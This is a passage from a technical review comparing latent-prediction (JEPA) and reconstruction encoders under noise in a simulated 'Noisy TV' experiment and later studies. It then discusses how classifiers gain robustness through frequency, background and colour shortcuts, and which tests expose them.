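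The published result should give both encoders' accuracy at every noise level, with intervals, the chance score and the noise present after clipping. If the curves cross, the text should include the crossing point, because an average over severities would hide it. The most useful single summary number is the ratio of noise variances at a stated accuracy. For A and B, that ratio is 3.8 at 75 per cent accuracy, and it should be reported alongside the fact that B is better below σ² = 1/3.

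## A comparison examined twice: latent prediction and reconstruction

The theory of Van Assel and colleagues predicts that joint-embedding methods will do better than reconstruction when irrelevant variation is stronger than the signal. A simulated experiment by Huang appears to confirm this for a JEPA, which predicts representations instead of pixels (latent prediction). The data come from known equations, so we can calculate what each method should have learned. Another group has since built a similar test and reached a different conclusion.

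### The "Noisy TV" experiment

The name comes from a thought experiment about a curious agent that gets stuck watching television static because it can never predict what comes next. In Huang's version, each observation x_t consists of 20 numbers made from a four-dimensional signal s_t and a four-dimensional distractor d_t:

x_t = C s_t + σ D d_t + e_t.

C and D are fixed random matrices whose columns have unit norm, and e_t is slight sensor noise. The signal rotates at each step and receives a random change with standard deviation 0.1. The distractor follows d_{t+1} = 0.9 d_t + v_t, where v_t has standard deviation 0.3, so it drifts instead of flickering. The multiplier σ scales the distractor and ranges from 0 to 8, giving each scaled coordinate a standard deviation of about 0.69σ.

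Every encoder is a single matrix that turns the 20 numbers into four, as many as the signal has. The JEPA predicts the representation of x_{t+1} from that of x_t. Its VICReg loss adds two terms to the prediction error. One keeps the standard deviation of each output above a floor, and the other penalises correlation between outputs. The variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs x_t from a random sample. The encoder sets the mean and variance of the sampling distribution, and a penalty keeps that distribution close to a standard normal. A third model, the pixel predictor, predicts the observation x_{t+1} from its representation of x_t.

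Huang trained each model on 6,000 consecutive observations, fitted a linear regression from its outputs to the signal, and measured R² on another 2,000 observations. The ratios in the table are calculated from those scores.

| σ | Signal-to-noise ratio | JEPA, signal R² | VAE, signal R² | Pixel predictor, signal R² | JEPA / VAE | JEPA, distractor R² | VAE, distractor R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
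| 0 | no distractor | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.93 | – | – |
| 1 | 15.8 dB | 0.930 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.96 | 0.178 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 9.8 dB | 0.930 | 0.853 | 0.889 | 1.09 | 0.172 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 6.3 dB | 0.841 | 0.770 | 0.801 | 1.09 | −0.003 | 0.393 |
| 4 | 3.8 dB | 0.999 | 0.730 | 0.756 | 1.37 | −0.010 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 1.8 dB | 0.930 | 0.681 | 0.717 | 1.37 | 0.183 | 0.492 |
| 6 | 0.3 dB | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.677 | 1.59 | −0.011 | 0.531 |
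| 7 | −1.1 dB | 0.929 | 0.566 | 0.631 | 1.64 | 0.191 | 0.574 |
| 8 | −2.2 dB | 0.930 | 0.499 | 0.578 | 1.86 | 0.183 | 0.620 |

The JEPA's R² is 0.96 times the VAE's at σ = 1 and 1.86 times the VAE's at σ = 8, where the VAE's outputs predict the distractor better than the signal. The ratio of unexplained variance changes even more. The VAE leaves 0.39 times as much variance unexplained as the JEPA at σ = 1 and 7.2 times as much at σ = 8.

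Huang concludes that reconstruction forces an encoder to model high-variance distractors, whereas a JEPA "will ignore the noise regardless of its magnitude". Huang gives the distractor's variance as up to 64 times the signal's, but the reported signal-to-noise ratio of −2.2 dB corresponds to 1.7 times. The figure of 64 is σ² at σ = 8, the factor by which the distractor's variance grows from σ = 1.

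### What the scores can show

Huang trained a new encoder at every σ, with the distractor in the training data, and refitted the probe each time. The table therefore compares how well methods learn from noisy data, not how well encoders trained on clean data handle noise. The same is true of the comparison of DINO and MAE.

The JEPA's score does not follow the noise level. It is 0.930 at five of the nine levels, including σ = 0, and 0.999 at σ = 4 and σ = 6. Huang attributes the dip at σ = 3 to noisy training targets, but distractor noise can't explain the 0.930 at σ = 0, where there is no distractor. The repeated values look more like the result of training that stops at one of a few solutions. Wherever a distractor is present and the signal score is about 0.93, the distractor R² is between 0.17 and 0.19, which is roughly what we would expect if three outputs held signal and the fourth held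 distractor.

These jumps affect the ratios. If the JEPA had reached 0.999 at σ = 1, its ratio to the VAE would have been 1.03 instead of 0.96, and the apparent crossing between σ = 1 and σ = 2 would have disappeared. The same score at σ = 8 would have given a ratio of 2.00. The table comes from one random seed, and Huang reports that with other seeds the JEPA sometimes fell below 0.5 at intermediate noise levels. At σ = 4, a score below 0.5 would give a ratio under 0.69, so with a different seed the VAE could have scored higher there.

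The distractor scores add less evidence than they seem to, because an encoder with only four outputs has to give up some of the signal to hold more of the distractor. If all coordinates varied equally and the outputs held nothing else, signal R² and distractor R² would add up to 1. At σ = 8, the sums are 1.11 for the JEPA and 1.12 for the VAE. They can exceed 1 because the signal's coordinates vary unequally, so dropping the one that varies least removes less than a quarter of the signal's variance.

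Huang also probed the two models differently, testing the JEPA's predictor for the next signal s_{t+1} and the VAE's encoder for the current signal s_t. But the JEPA's predictor is a 4 × 4 matrix applied to the encoder's output, so a linear probe could find anything in the encoder's output that it finds in the predictor's. The next signal is also almost exactly a rotation of the current one, so a linear probe can read both about equally well from the same output. Moving the JEPA's probe to its encoder would therefore probably not lower its score. With a nonlinear predictor, the choice of layer could matter much more.

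Huang also offers a proof that a JEPA need not encode a nuisance. The proof assumes that the nuisance does not help predict the future representation once the signal is known. This distractor violates that assumption if the encoder includes it, because its current value predicts 81 per cent of the variance of its next one. The proof also shows only that the encoder can leave the nuisance out without doing worse, not that training will leave it out.

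### Why four outputs are too few

The variances of the components explain most of the VAE's decline. Each distractor coordinate has a variance of 0.3²/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.47 before scaling, and 0.47σ² after it. The reported 15.8 dB at σ = 1 means that the signal's variance is 38 times this, or about 18 per coordinate. (Huang describes the signal's variance as constant, but a rotation preserves length and each step adds new noise, so the expected variance keeps growing. This is how steps of 0.1 produce so strong a signal.)

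Suppose for simplicity that the eight components lie in perpendicular directions. An encoder with four outputs can keep four of them, and the squared reconstruction error is the total variance of the other four.

| σ | Variance per signal coordinate | Variance per distractor coordinate | Error if the outputs hold the signal | Error if they hold the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 72 |
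| 4 | 18 | 7.6 | 30 | 72 |
| 6 | 18 | 17 | 68 | 72 |
| 8 | 18 | 30 | 121 | 72 |

Above σ = 6.2, keeping the distractor gives a lower reconstruction error. This simple model predicts a sudden switch, but the VAE's score falls gradually from σ = 2. In the real data, the columns of C and D overlap and some signal directions are much weaker than others, so the distractor displaces the weakest ones first.

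Predicting the next observation helps only a little. The current distractor accounts for 81 per cent of the variance of the next one, so a pixel predictor gains 0.81 × 0.47σ² by tracking a distractor coordinate and nearly 18 by tracking a signal coordinate. The noise level above which tracking a distractor gains more therefore rises from σ = 6.2 to about 6.8. This fits the table, where the pixel predictor beats the VAE by a small margin at every level from σ = 1 upwards.

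The JEPA's outputs must each have roughly the same variance, so its loss depends on the share of a component's variance that can't be predicted one step ahead. This share is about 0.06 per cent (0.01/18) for the signal and 19 per cent for the distractor. Multiplying the distractor by σ doesn't change its share. At every noise level, the JEPA's best solution is therefore to encode the signal, which would give an R² close to 1. Where it scored 0.930, it failed to find that solution.

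### A second group repeats the test

In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (March 2026), Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko examined the same question on a similar simulated system. They multiplied the signal's rotation by a factor α below 1, which keeps the signal's variance constant. Their first comparison looked even worse for reconstruction than Huang's. As noise grew, the VAE's score fell almost to zero while the JEPA's stayed high. A weaker signal could explain the steeper fall. For example, with α = 0.99 and random steps of 0.1, the signal's variance would settle at about 0.5, which the distractor would match at σ = 1.

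The researchers suspected that the comparison was unfair because the JEPA learned from the order of the observations and the VAE did not, so they gave the VAE a predictor and trained it to reconstruct the next observation as well. The VAE's score no longer fell to zero but typically reached only 10 to 20 per cent. They then tried predicting the next representation while reconstructing the current observation. The encoder shrank its outputs, which reduces the prediction error without making anything more predictable. Adding penalties against shrinking made the reconstruction worse.

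The next baseline, an untrained encoder with random weights, beat both the VAE and the version with a predictor. In a system like this, four random outputs mix signal and distractor, so when the two have equal variance, symmetry gives an average R² of about 0.5 for each. A reconstruction encoder instead learns to encode whatever varies most, so once the distractor dominates, training makes it worse than a random encoder. This result is evidence against reconstruction with four outputs. Without the random baseline, a score of 0.5 from a trained encoder would look like partial success.

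Potapov and colleagues also removed reconstruction but kept prediction. They froze the encoder while training the predictor, then froze the predictor while training the encoder. This variant performed similarly to the JEPA, usually a little worse and sometimes better. They present their scores as plots and warn that the scores can vary considerably between runs, so small differences between these methods mean little.

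In a principal component analysis (PCA), the four components with the most variance scored about as well as the VAE. When noise was strong, components 5 to 8 scored better than the JEPA and were more stable. This showed that the distractor had pushed the signal out of the top four components and into the next four.

Components 5 to 8 are still not a usable method, because at low noise they hold mostly distractor, and someone who did not already know the answer would not know which four components to pick. Keeping all eight avoids the choice but gives the probe twice as many inputs as the JEPA provides. This is a fair alternative for a user who can use eight numbers, but not a fair test of which method chooses the best four.

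Potapov and colleagues designed a gated autoencoder to make the choice automatically. It reconstructs the observation from more than four outputs, and a trainable gate selects the four that go to the predictor. Each output is a weighted sum of the observed values, and they fixed the length of each set of weights at 1 to prevent the shrinking. The gated autoencoder matched or beat the JEPA on this system, so an encoder can use a reconstruction loss and still select the signal. It had trouble at σ = 0 because a distractor that is always zero is perfectly predictable, but an extra loss term partly fixed this.

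The gated autoencoder's designers developed and tested it on the same system, and they set it to select four outputs, the true size of the signal. It would lose this advantage on other systems, and they leave open whether it would work with nonlinear encoders or high-dimensional data. Huang's models also benefited from having four outputs, which matched the size of the signal.

Reconstruction could have worked even with four outputs. Squared error treats the decoder's errors as independent noise of equal strength in every observed value, so only the representation can account for a strong distractor that affects many values together. Potapov and colleagues point out that a correct generative model could assign the distractor to the error and keep its four variables for the signal, although they consider this difficult in practice.

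### When the background is easier to predict

A JEPA favours what it can predict, which in the "Noisy TV" system happens to be the signal. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the background is also predictable. Each sequence showed a dot moving over a background for 17 time steps, and the models also received the dot's movement at each step. The background was either random noise or a CIFAR-10 photograph, and it changed either at every step or only between sequences.

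With a changing background, all the methods located the dot well. With a fixed background, reconstruction still worked for backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot, but JEPAs trained with VICReg or SimCLR losses failed. The results cover three random seeds, and Sobal and colleagues tuned every method separately for each type and level of noise. Adding a second, stationary dot instead of noise caused a similar failure.

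The reason is that the VICReg loss can be zero even if the encoder ignores the dot. Suppose the encoder copies D independent background values into its D outputs. The background does not change within a sequence, so a predictor that returns its input has zero error. The outputs vary enough between sequences to satisfy the variance term and are uncorrelated, which satisfies the covariance term, so the total loss is zero. The dot is also predictable, since the model has information about how it will move, but encoding it can't reduce the loss any further.

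A single frame looks the same in both conditions, with the same σ and signal-to-noise ratio, but the result of comparing the JEPA with reconstruction depends on whether the next frame repeats the background. A robustness ratio for encoders trained on sequences therefore needs to be reported with a description of how the noise changes over time.

Tuning also changed the result. Under strong changing noise, the JEPAs worked without new settings, but reconstruction did much worse unless it was retuned. A researcher who uses one set of training settings throughout, as Huang did, could therefore find a JEPA advantage that careful tuning would shrink.

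### Does a deeper encoder avoid noise?

*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies which features latent prediction and reconstruction learn first. It uses encoders with L linear layers and data whose features do not affect one another. For each feature, λ is the covariance between its value in the input and in the target, and ρ is λ divided by its variance in the input. A feature that varies strongly but is hard to predict can have a large λ and a small ρ.

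When λ and ρ ranked the features in the same order, both methods learned them in that order. When the rankings were opposite, reconstruction still learned the features with the largest λ first, but the JEPA started with those with the largest ρ. If training stops early in this second case, the two encoders may share hardly any features.

The final strength of a feature in the encoder, starting from small weights, is

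JEPA: ρ^L

reconstruction: ρ^(L/(L+1)).

With one layer, the JEPA gives a feature with ρ = 0.9 a strength of 0.90 and a feature with ρ = 0.5 a strength of 0.50, while reconstruction gives them 0.95 and 0.71. With five layers, the JEPA's strengths are 0.59 and 0.03, a ratio of 19, and reconstruction's are 0.92 and 0.56, a ratio of 1.6. So the JEPA's bias toward predictable features comes largely from depth.

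Huang's encoders have one layer. The signal's ρ is nearly 1 if we ignore its rotation, and the distractor's is 0.9, so this mechanism would barely separate them. The VICReg terms, which put all outputs on the same scale, better explain why Huang's JEPA worked. Littwin and colleagues analysed a different kind of JEPA, which relies on a stop-gradient instead of such terms.

Their formula also agrees with the failure that Sobal and colleagues found. A fixed background has ρ = 1, so it keeps its full strength at any depth. A deeper encoder removes unpredictable features but not irrelevant ones that are easy to predict.

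### Newer evidence on slow features

The problem persists with newer training methods. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on the video game Pong and tested what a probe could recover. LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA, had an error of 0.002 for the score, which changes slowly, but 1.002 for both the ball and the bats. These errors appear to be scaled so that guessing the average would give an error of 1. An encoder with random weights had errors of 0.721 for the ball and 0.478 for the bats, so latent prediction did worse than the random baseline on both, as reconstruction had for Potapov and colleagues.

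MotionJEPA, which Karmann and colleagues designed to capture visual changes, reduced the errors to 0.122 for the ball and 0.004 for the bats, and kept the error for the score at 0.005. A JEPA can therefore avoid slow-feature failure, at least in a simple game. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) report a related weakness, which they call "physical representation laziness", in very dynamic environments, even when regularisation prevents the representation from collapsing.

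Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that predictability should be judged for sets of features, not for each one separately. A traffic light may change at random, but its colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop. They show that an ideally trained JEPA selects, among the feature sets that fit its capacity, the set S whose current values Y_t(S) carry the most information about its own next values:

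maximise I(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S)).

This is the same as minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the uncertainty about the set's next values that would remain even given the full current observation. The second is the extra uncertainty from using only the set's current values to predict the next ones. A fixed background adds nothing to either term, but a background that changes at random adds all of its own uncertainty, so the encoder drops it unless it helps predict something else.

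To test the exception, Levy and colleagues combined two images with a simulated traffic light and gave the encoder only three outputs. At each step, a new image replaced one of the two. The light determined which with probability q, and otherwise the choice was random. The light's next colour was always random. As q increased, a probe read the light's colour more accurately from the representation, although the light was no easier to predict.

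The experiment is small, with three training runs per setting, and Levy and colleagues have not measured the effect in large systems trained on natural video. It still matters for the "Noisy TV" result, because there the distractor never affects the signal. A distractor unrelated to everything else is the easiest kind for a JEPA to discard. A related distractor, such as street noise that gets louder when a car approaches, might stay in the representation because it helps predict the car.

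### Controls that would have changed the conclusion

A linear regression from the 20 observed values to the signal would have given Huang's experiment an upper limit on R². The signal and distractor together occupy only eight of the 20 dimensions, so a matrix can cancel the distractor exactly, leaving the signal plus sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The regression's R² would therefore be close to 1 at every σ. The distractor destroys almost no information about the signal, so the VAE's 0.499 reflects what its four-output encoder kept.

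The number of outputs, four here, is also easy to vary. With eight, a reconstruction encoder has room for both the signal and the distractor, and a linear probe could then separate them. If the VAE's score returned to nearly 1, the conclusion would change from "reconstruction fails under strong noise" to "reconstruction needs more outputs than latent prediction", which is narrower but still useful when representations have to be small.

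Repeating the experiment with perhaps ten seeds and equal tuning for every method at each σ would show how much of the 1.86 ratio is due to the methods. The JEPA would probably keep its advantage at σ = 8, since the component variances explain why the VAE does badly there. At σ = 1 and in the middle of the range, the order could reverse.

Varying the distractor's persistence, which Huang fixed at 0.9, would be the most informative change. With a persistence of φ, the unpredictable share of the distractor's variance is 1 − φ². When φ exceeds about 0.9997, this share falls below the signal's, which is 0.06 per cent. An ideally trained JEPA should then encode the distractor, however weak it is, as long as it is distinguishable from the sensor noise. In the system of Potapov and colleagues, the same reversal should occur if α is below 0.9, because the signal would then be less predictable than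 the distractor. Their gated autoencoder also selects by predictability, so it should fail in the same way. Neither paper reports this test.

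## When robustness comes from shortcuts, and the tests that show it

An encoder can score well on noisy photographs of dogs by detecting the lawns they stand on, but it will fail when a dog is on sand. Adding noise can't expose this shortcut, because the dogs are still on lawns. The researcher also has to change something else in the photograph, and the right change depends on how the encoder came to tolerate the noise.

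### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's simplest example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when a shape's location no longer indicated its class.

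At least three rules fit those training images. One uses shape, one counts white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one uses location. All three would score equally well on a test set with the same arrangement. Varying the size of the shapes would rule out counting pixels, and moving the shapes would rule out location.

Such a rule relies on a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the data at hand but stops doing so when something breaks the accidental link between them. An overfitted feature, by contrast, already fails on new images from the same source. A semantic feature, such as the shape of the star, keeps predicting the label when accidental cues change. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Grass is a shortcut for a dog detector but not for a program that classifies landscapes.

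Researchers still define shortcuts in different ways. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three definitions: a feature that fails when the data change, one whose link with the label is not causal, and one that a small adversarial change can destroy. A feature that withstands noise may be a shortcut by one definition but not another. For example, an average colour that survives heavy grain may fail in new surroundings, which meets the first definition, but a small adversarial change may not destroy it, so it may not meet the third.

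Their own definition of shortcut bias compares two features, such as the colour and class of a digit, using pairs of inputs that match on one feature and differ on the other. Each pair scores 1 if the model gives both inputs the same answer and 0 otherwise, minus 1 if the true labels are the same. A model that uses only colour scores 0 − 1 = −1 on pairs with different colours and the same class, and 1 − 0 = 1 on pairs with the same colour and different classes. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two averages, here (1 − (−1))/2 = 1. A model that classifies every digit correctly scores 0 on both kinds of pair, so its bias is 0.

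Li, Gai and Zhang prove that any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut feature under this definition. The result is weaker than it seems, because the model's own answers, treated as a feature, usually satisfy the definition. A useful test therefore starts with a specific feature that might be a shortcut, such as background or colour.

### Coarse content that survives the grain

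Averaging each 8 × 8 block of pixels reduces the σ of independent noise from 0.38, the strongest Gaussian severity in ImageNet-C, to 0.38/8 = 0.0475. An encoder that used only these averages would reduce the dog photograph to a 28 × 28 grid of coloured squares with little visible grain. Researchers often describe this in terms of spatial frequency, which is how rapidly a picture varies from place to place. Broad patches of light and colour are low frequencies, and fur and whiskers are high ones. Independent noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so as σ grows it hides the high ones first, because they are weaker in the picture.

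An image classifier can reach moderate accuracy using only coarse content. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs containing only their lowest frequencies. The pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy stayed above 30 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Classifiers trained and tested on only the high frequencies, which people can barely see, exceeded 50 per cent. Both kinds of content predict the class, so training determines which one a network relies on.

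Training on noise makes a classifier rely more on low frequencies. Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained on Gaussian noise and one with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies before the picture reaches the network. The accuracies below are averages over five severities, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Test images | Ordinary, % | Trained on noise, % | Low-pass filter, % | Trained on noise / ordinary |
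|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 0.97 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 1.36 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 60.0 | 1.53 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 0.80 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 0.69 |

The robustness ratio for accuracy is well above 1 for noise and well below 1 for fog and reduced contrast, which mostly alter low frequencies. The filter showed the same pattern to a smaller degree. It raised accuracy by about 7 points under shot noise and lowered it by 8 in fog, so discarding fine detail is enough to gain some accuracy under noise.

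Changing the noise's spectrum tests whether robustness comes from relying on coarse content. Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise to contain only low or only high frequencies, keeping its total strength the same. The ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but the noise-trained classifier was far better when the noise contained only high frequencies. If encoder A's lead over encoder B vanishes when the noise moves to low frequencies at the same σ, the lead probably came from coarse content.

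A classifier can become more robust to noise without becoming less robust to fog. One trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image alterations, was 78 per cent accurate under shot noise and 95 per cent in fog, better than the ordinary classifier on both.

More recent work finds that classifiers rely heavily on low frequencies in images other than the usual photographs of objects. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tissue samples, textiles, ground surfaces and other images in which fine texture identifies the class. They split each picture into frequency components, removed more and more of the lowest ones, and retrained the classifier each time. Classifiers trained on complete pictures got most of their accuracy from a few low-frequency components. Removing some of those components raised accuracy on familiar data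 by up to 10 per cent, so the higher frequencies were more useful for identifying the class. On CIFAR-10, the gain was only 0.6 per cent.

In the same study, mild Gaussian blur hardly affected the classifiers, but mild fog lowered their accuracy by as much as 70 per cent. Testing only blur would have made them look robust. Removing low frequencies from the training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40 per cent. Şirin and colleagues report that frozen encoders such as DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP can have the same weakness. Their definition of "shortcut" is broader than that of Geirhos and colleagues because it includes features that lower accuracy even on familiar data.

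A frequency shortcut can lie outside the low frequencies. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies from which a classifier could still recognise a class. Their search has six rounds, each keeping 60 per cent of the frequencies left by the previous one, so about 5 per cent of the spectrum remains (0.6⁶). They count a class as subject to a shortcut if the classifier recognises more than a chosen share of its pictures from those frequencies alone. They found such classes in convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet. Most of the shortcuts were textures, which helped recognition on new test sets that kept the texture and hurt it on renditions such as drawings and toys.

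The criterion counts only correct recognitions of the class, so a network that labelled every heavily filtered picture "bottle", as AlexNet and GoogLeNet did with strong noise, would appear to have a shortcut for bottles. Counting how often the network also gives that label to pictures of other classes would correct this flaw.

A low-pass control requires no search and no encoder. It fits a linear probe to a 28 × 28 grid of block averages from each noisy photograph, in three colours (2,352 numbers). Suppose this probe gets 38 per cent at σ = 0.38. If encoder A gets 40 per cent at the same noise level, a linear readout of blurred colour is enough to nearly match it. If A gets 65 per cent, such a readout can't explain its score. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network makes the control stricter, because the network can also use outlines that survive the blur.

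### Simple cues and large backgrounds

A lawn also stays detectable under noise because it covers many pixels. If a cue changes n pixel values by a each, the best detector under independent noise with standard deviation σ has a discriminability of a√n/σ. At σ = 0.38, a lawn that changes 20,000 values by 0.05 has a discriminability of 0.05 × 141/0.38 = 18.6, so detection is almost error-free. A detail of the dog's face that changes 25 values by 0.1 has a discriminability of only 1.3, which allows at most 75 per cent accuracy for two classes. The background therefore stays detectable at noise levels that hide the face.

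Networks also tend to prefer large cues in images without added noise. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They trained a network on images with a circle and a square, whose colours each predicted the class. When both cues were 90 per cent reliable, the network relied more on the circle as its area grew relative to the square's. It favoured a larger circle even when the circle was less reliable than the square. In their synthetic data, linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

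In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found that neural networks had an extreme preference for simple cues. They counted a cue as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the classes. One dataset placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing 0 with cars and 1 with trucks. Four network designs used only the digit and reached 100 per cent accuracy, although one design could reach 95.4 per cent from the photographs alone. In synthetic data, networks relied on a simple cue that allowed 95 per cent accuracy, even though every complex cue allowed 100 per cent.

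Relying on a simple cue does not make a network robust in general. In one of the synthetic datasets, a network that used all d features would have a margin (the distance from an input to the decision boundary) that grows like √d. The trained networks relied on one feature and had a much smaller margin, so an adversary could defeat them with a small change to that feature. Under random noise, a simple cue helps only if it is large compared with the noise that reaches it, and using several cues can help more. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained a series of networks, each using features that the earlier ones had ignored, and found that the combined model was significantly more robust to Gaussian noise.

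Noise in the training data can strengthen a network's preference for a simple cue. Li, Gai and Zhang trained networks on coloured digits, where colour was a shortcut for the class. The networks learned colour first and the digits later. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the inputs made the networks rely more on colour, even though the noise was unrelated to the class. Smaller training batches reduced this reliance. The effect could matter for comparisons such as Van Assel and colleagues' study of DINO and MAE, where each encoder learned from noisy photographs. More severe noise might have changed which cues the encoders learned as well as how much of each photograph they could use.

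Frozen encoders retain a lot of background information. In *Evaluating The Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Background/Foreground Removal*, Cadet, Aloufi and colleagues (2023) separated objects from their backgrounds in Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. They scored linear probes on each part by accuracy averaged over classes.

| Encoder | Whole photograph, % | Object only, % | Background only, % | Outside a central circle, % |
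|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97 | 96 | 89 | 83 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 93 | 89 | 75 | 62 |
| VICReg | 92 | 88 | 73 | 56 |
| SwAV | 91 | 87 | 72 | 55 |
| MAE | 69 | 71 | 37 | 25 |

DINOv2's accuracy is 1.4 times MAE's on whole photographs and 2.4 times MAE's on backgrounds alone. The background could therefore help DINO-type encoders lead under noise, although nobody has shown that it does. The DINOv2 model here is also much larger than most encoders. The results vary by dataset, and on CIFAR-100 DINOv2's accuracy fell from 86 per cent on whole pictures to 31 per cent on backgrounds.

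Cutting out an object leaves a hole with the object's outline, so the "background only" pictures may still reveal its shape. The last column avoids this by masking a circle, but parts of a large object can extend beyond the circle. In both cases, the score shows what the encoder retains and what the surroundings reveal about the class, but not whether a probe fitted to whole photographs uses the background. JEPAs that encode a fixed background in place of a moving dot are a clearer case of a shortcut, because the dot is missing from the representation.

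### Randomising the cue

A researcher can test whether a classifier uses a cue by breaking the cue's link with the label and leaving everything else unchanged. Shah and colleagues do this with randomised accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy after they replace the suspected feature in each input with the same feature from a randomly chosen input. If accuracy falls to chance, the classifier depended on that feature. In a second test, they randomise all the other features, and if accuracy doesn't change, the classifier was ignoring them.

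One way to test whether a model relies on backgrounds is to cut out each dog and paste it onto a background from a random class. Pasting leaves unnatural edges, which could lower accuracy by themselves, so the control is to paste each dog onto the background of another image from its own class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the model relies on the class of the background.

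Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, used this kind of test on a far smaller cue. They changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, choosing its position and colour according to the image's class. A network trained on these images got only 15.5 per cent of normal images right. When they shuffled the altered pixels at random among the training images, the network's answer matched the pixel's class 72 per cent of the time. A network trained on normal images matched it 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Shortcuts can therefore be small details that are easy to miss by eye. A one-pixel cue is unlikely to make a network robust to strong noise, though, because the network can't average out the noise over several pixels.

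A cue test should also include an encoder known to use the cue. Klabunde and colleagues' protocol for benchmarking similarity measures offers a way to make one. They trained groups of five models on data with planted shortcuts that revealed the label in all, some or none of the training examples, then took representations from a test set with random shortcuts. If a background or colour test can't distinguish such models, a null result for encoders A and B means little.

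### A planted colour at high noise

A robustness ratio can reverse, as in this example. A researcher adds a faint tint to each photograph in a ten-class test, using a different colour for each class, and then adds noise with σ = 0.38. Encoder A classifies 80 per cent of the photographs correctly and encoder B classifies 60 per cent correctly. The researcher then assigns the tints at random, keeping the photographs and the noise the same.

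| Tint at σ = 0.38 | A's accuracy, % | B's accuracy, % | A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the class | 80 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Random | 30 | 55 | 0.55 |

A's lead came from the tint. The noise barely obscured it, because averaging one colour over all 50,176 pixels reduces the noise to 0.38/224 = 0.0017, and a tint of 0.05 is 29 times as large. B made little use of the tint, so B is the better encoder wherever the tint is unreliable. The ratio of 1.33 is the right one to use where the tint is reliable, as on a production line with fixed lighting for each product.

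Random tints still match the class a tenth of the time. If A is 80 per cent accurate on the photographs with matching tints, it must be (30 − 0.1 × 80)/0.9 = 24.4 per cent accurate on the others. The same calculation gives 54.4 per cent for B, so the ratio is 0.45. Randomising a cue therefore produces different numbers from always making it wrong, and a report has to state which the researcher did.

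Removing the tint helps explain why A fell to 30 per cent. If A gets 58 per cent without the tint, its representation contains information about the object, but a wrong tint overrides it. If A still gets only 30 per cent, its representation contains little useful information besides the tint.

The researcher should also randomise the tint in clean photographs. Suppose A's accuracy then falls from 90 to 85 per cent, a loss of 5 points compared with 50 in noise. This would mean that A relies on the tint mainly when noise hides the object. Testing for shortcuts only on clean photographs would not reveal this, so anyone claiming robustness should run the cue test at the same noise level as the ratio.

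### When texture and shape disagree

Cue-conflict tests use images in which two cues indicate different classes, so one cue is always wrong. The best-known example, which Geirhos and colleagues reproduce, is a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Standard networks classify it as an elephant, while people usually go by shape. Because noise can destroy fine detail such as texture, many researchers expected networks that used shape to be more robust.

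A test that forces a network to choose between two conflicting cues shows which cue it follows, but not how well it could use the other alone. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and measured the effect on people and networks. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training and newer architectures substantially reduce this reliance. The two kinds of test measure different things, so this finding doesn't prove the conflict results wrong, but it does make "texture-biased" a poor summary of what a network can use.

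Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, combined conflict with suppression. They overlaid a texture on each CIFAR-10 photograph and, while fitting probes to frozen features, varied how often the texture matched the class. The features came from raw pixels and six trained networks, including DINOv2 and a CLIP-type model, and the results are averages over all seven.

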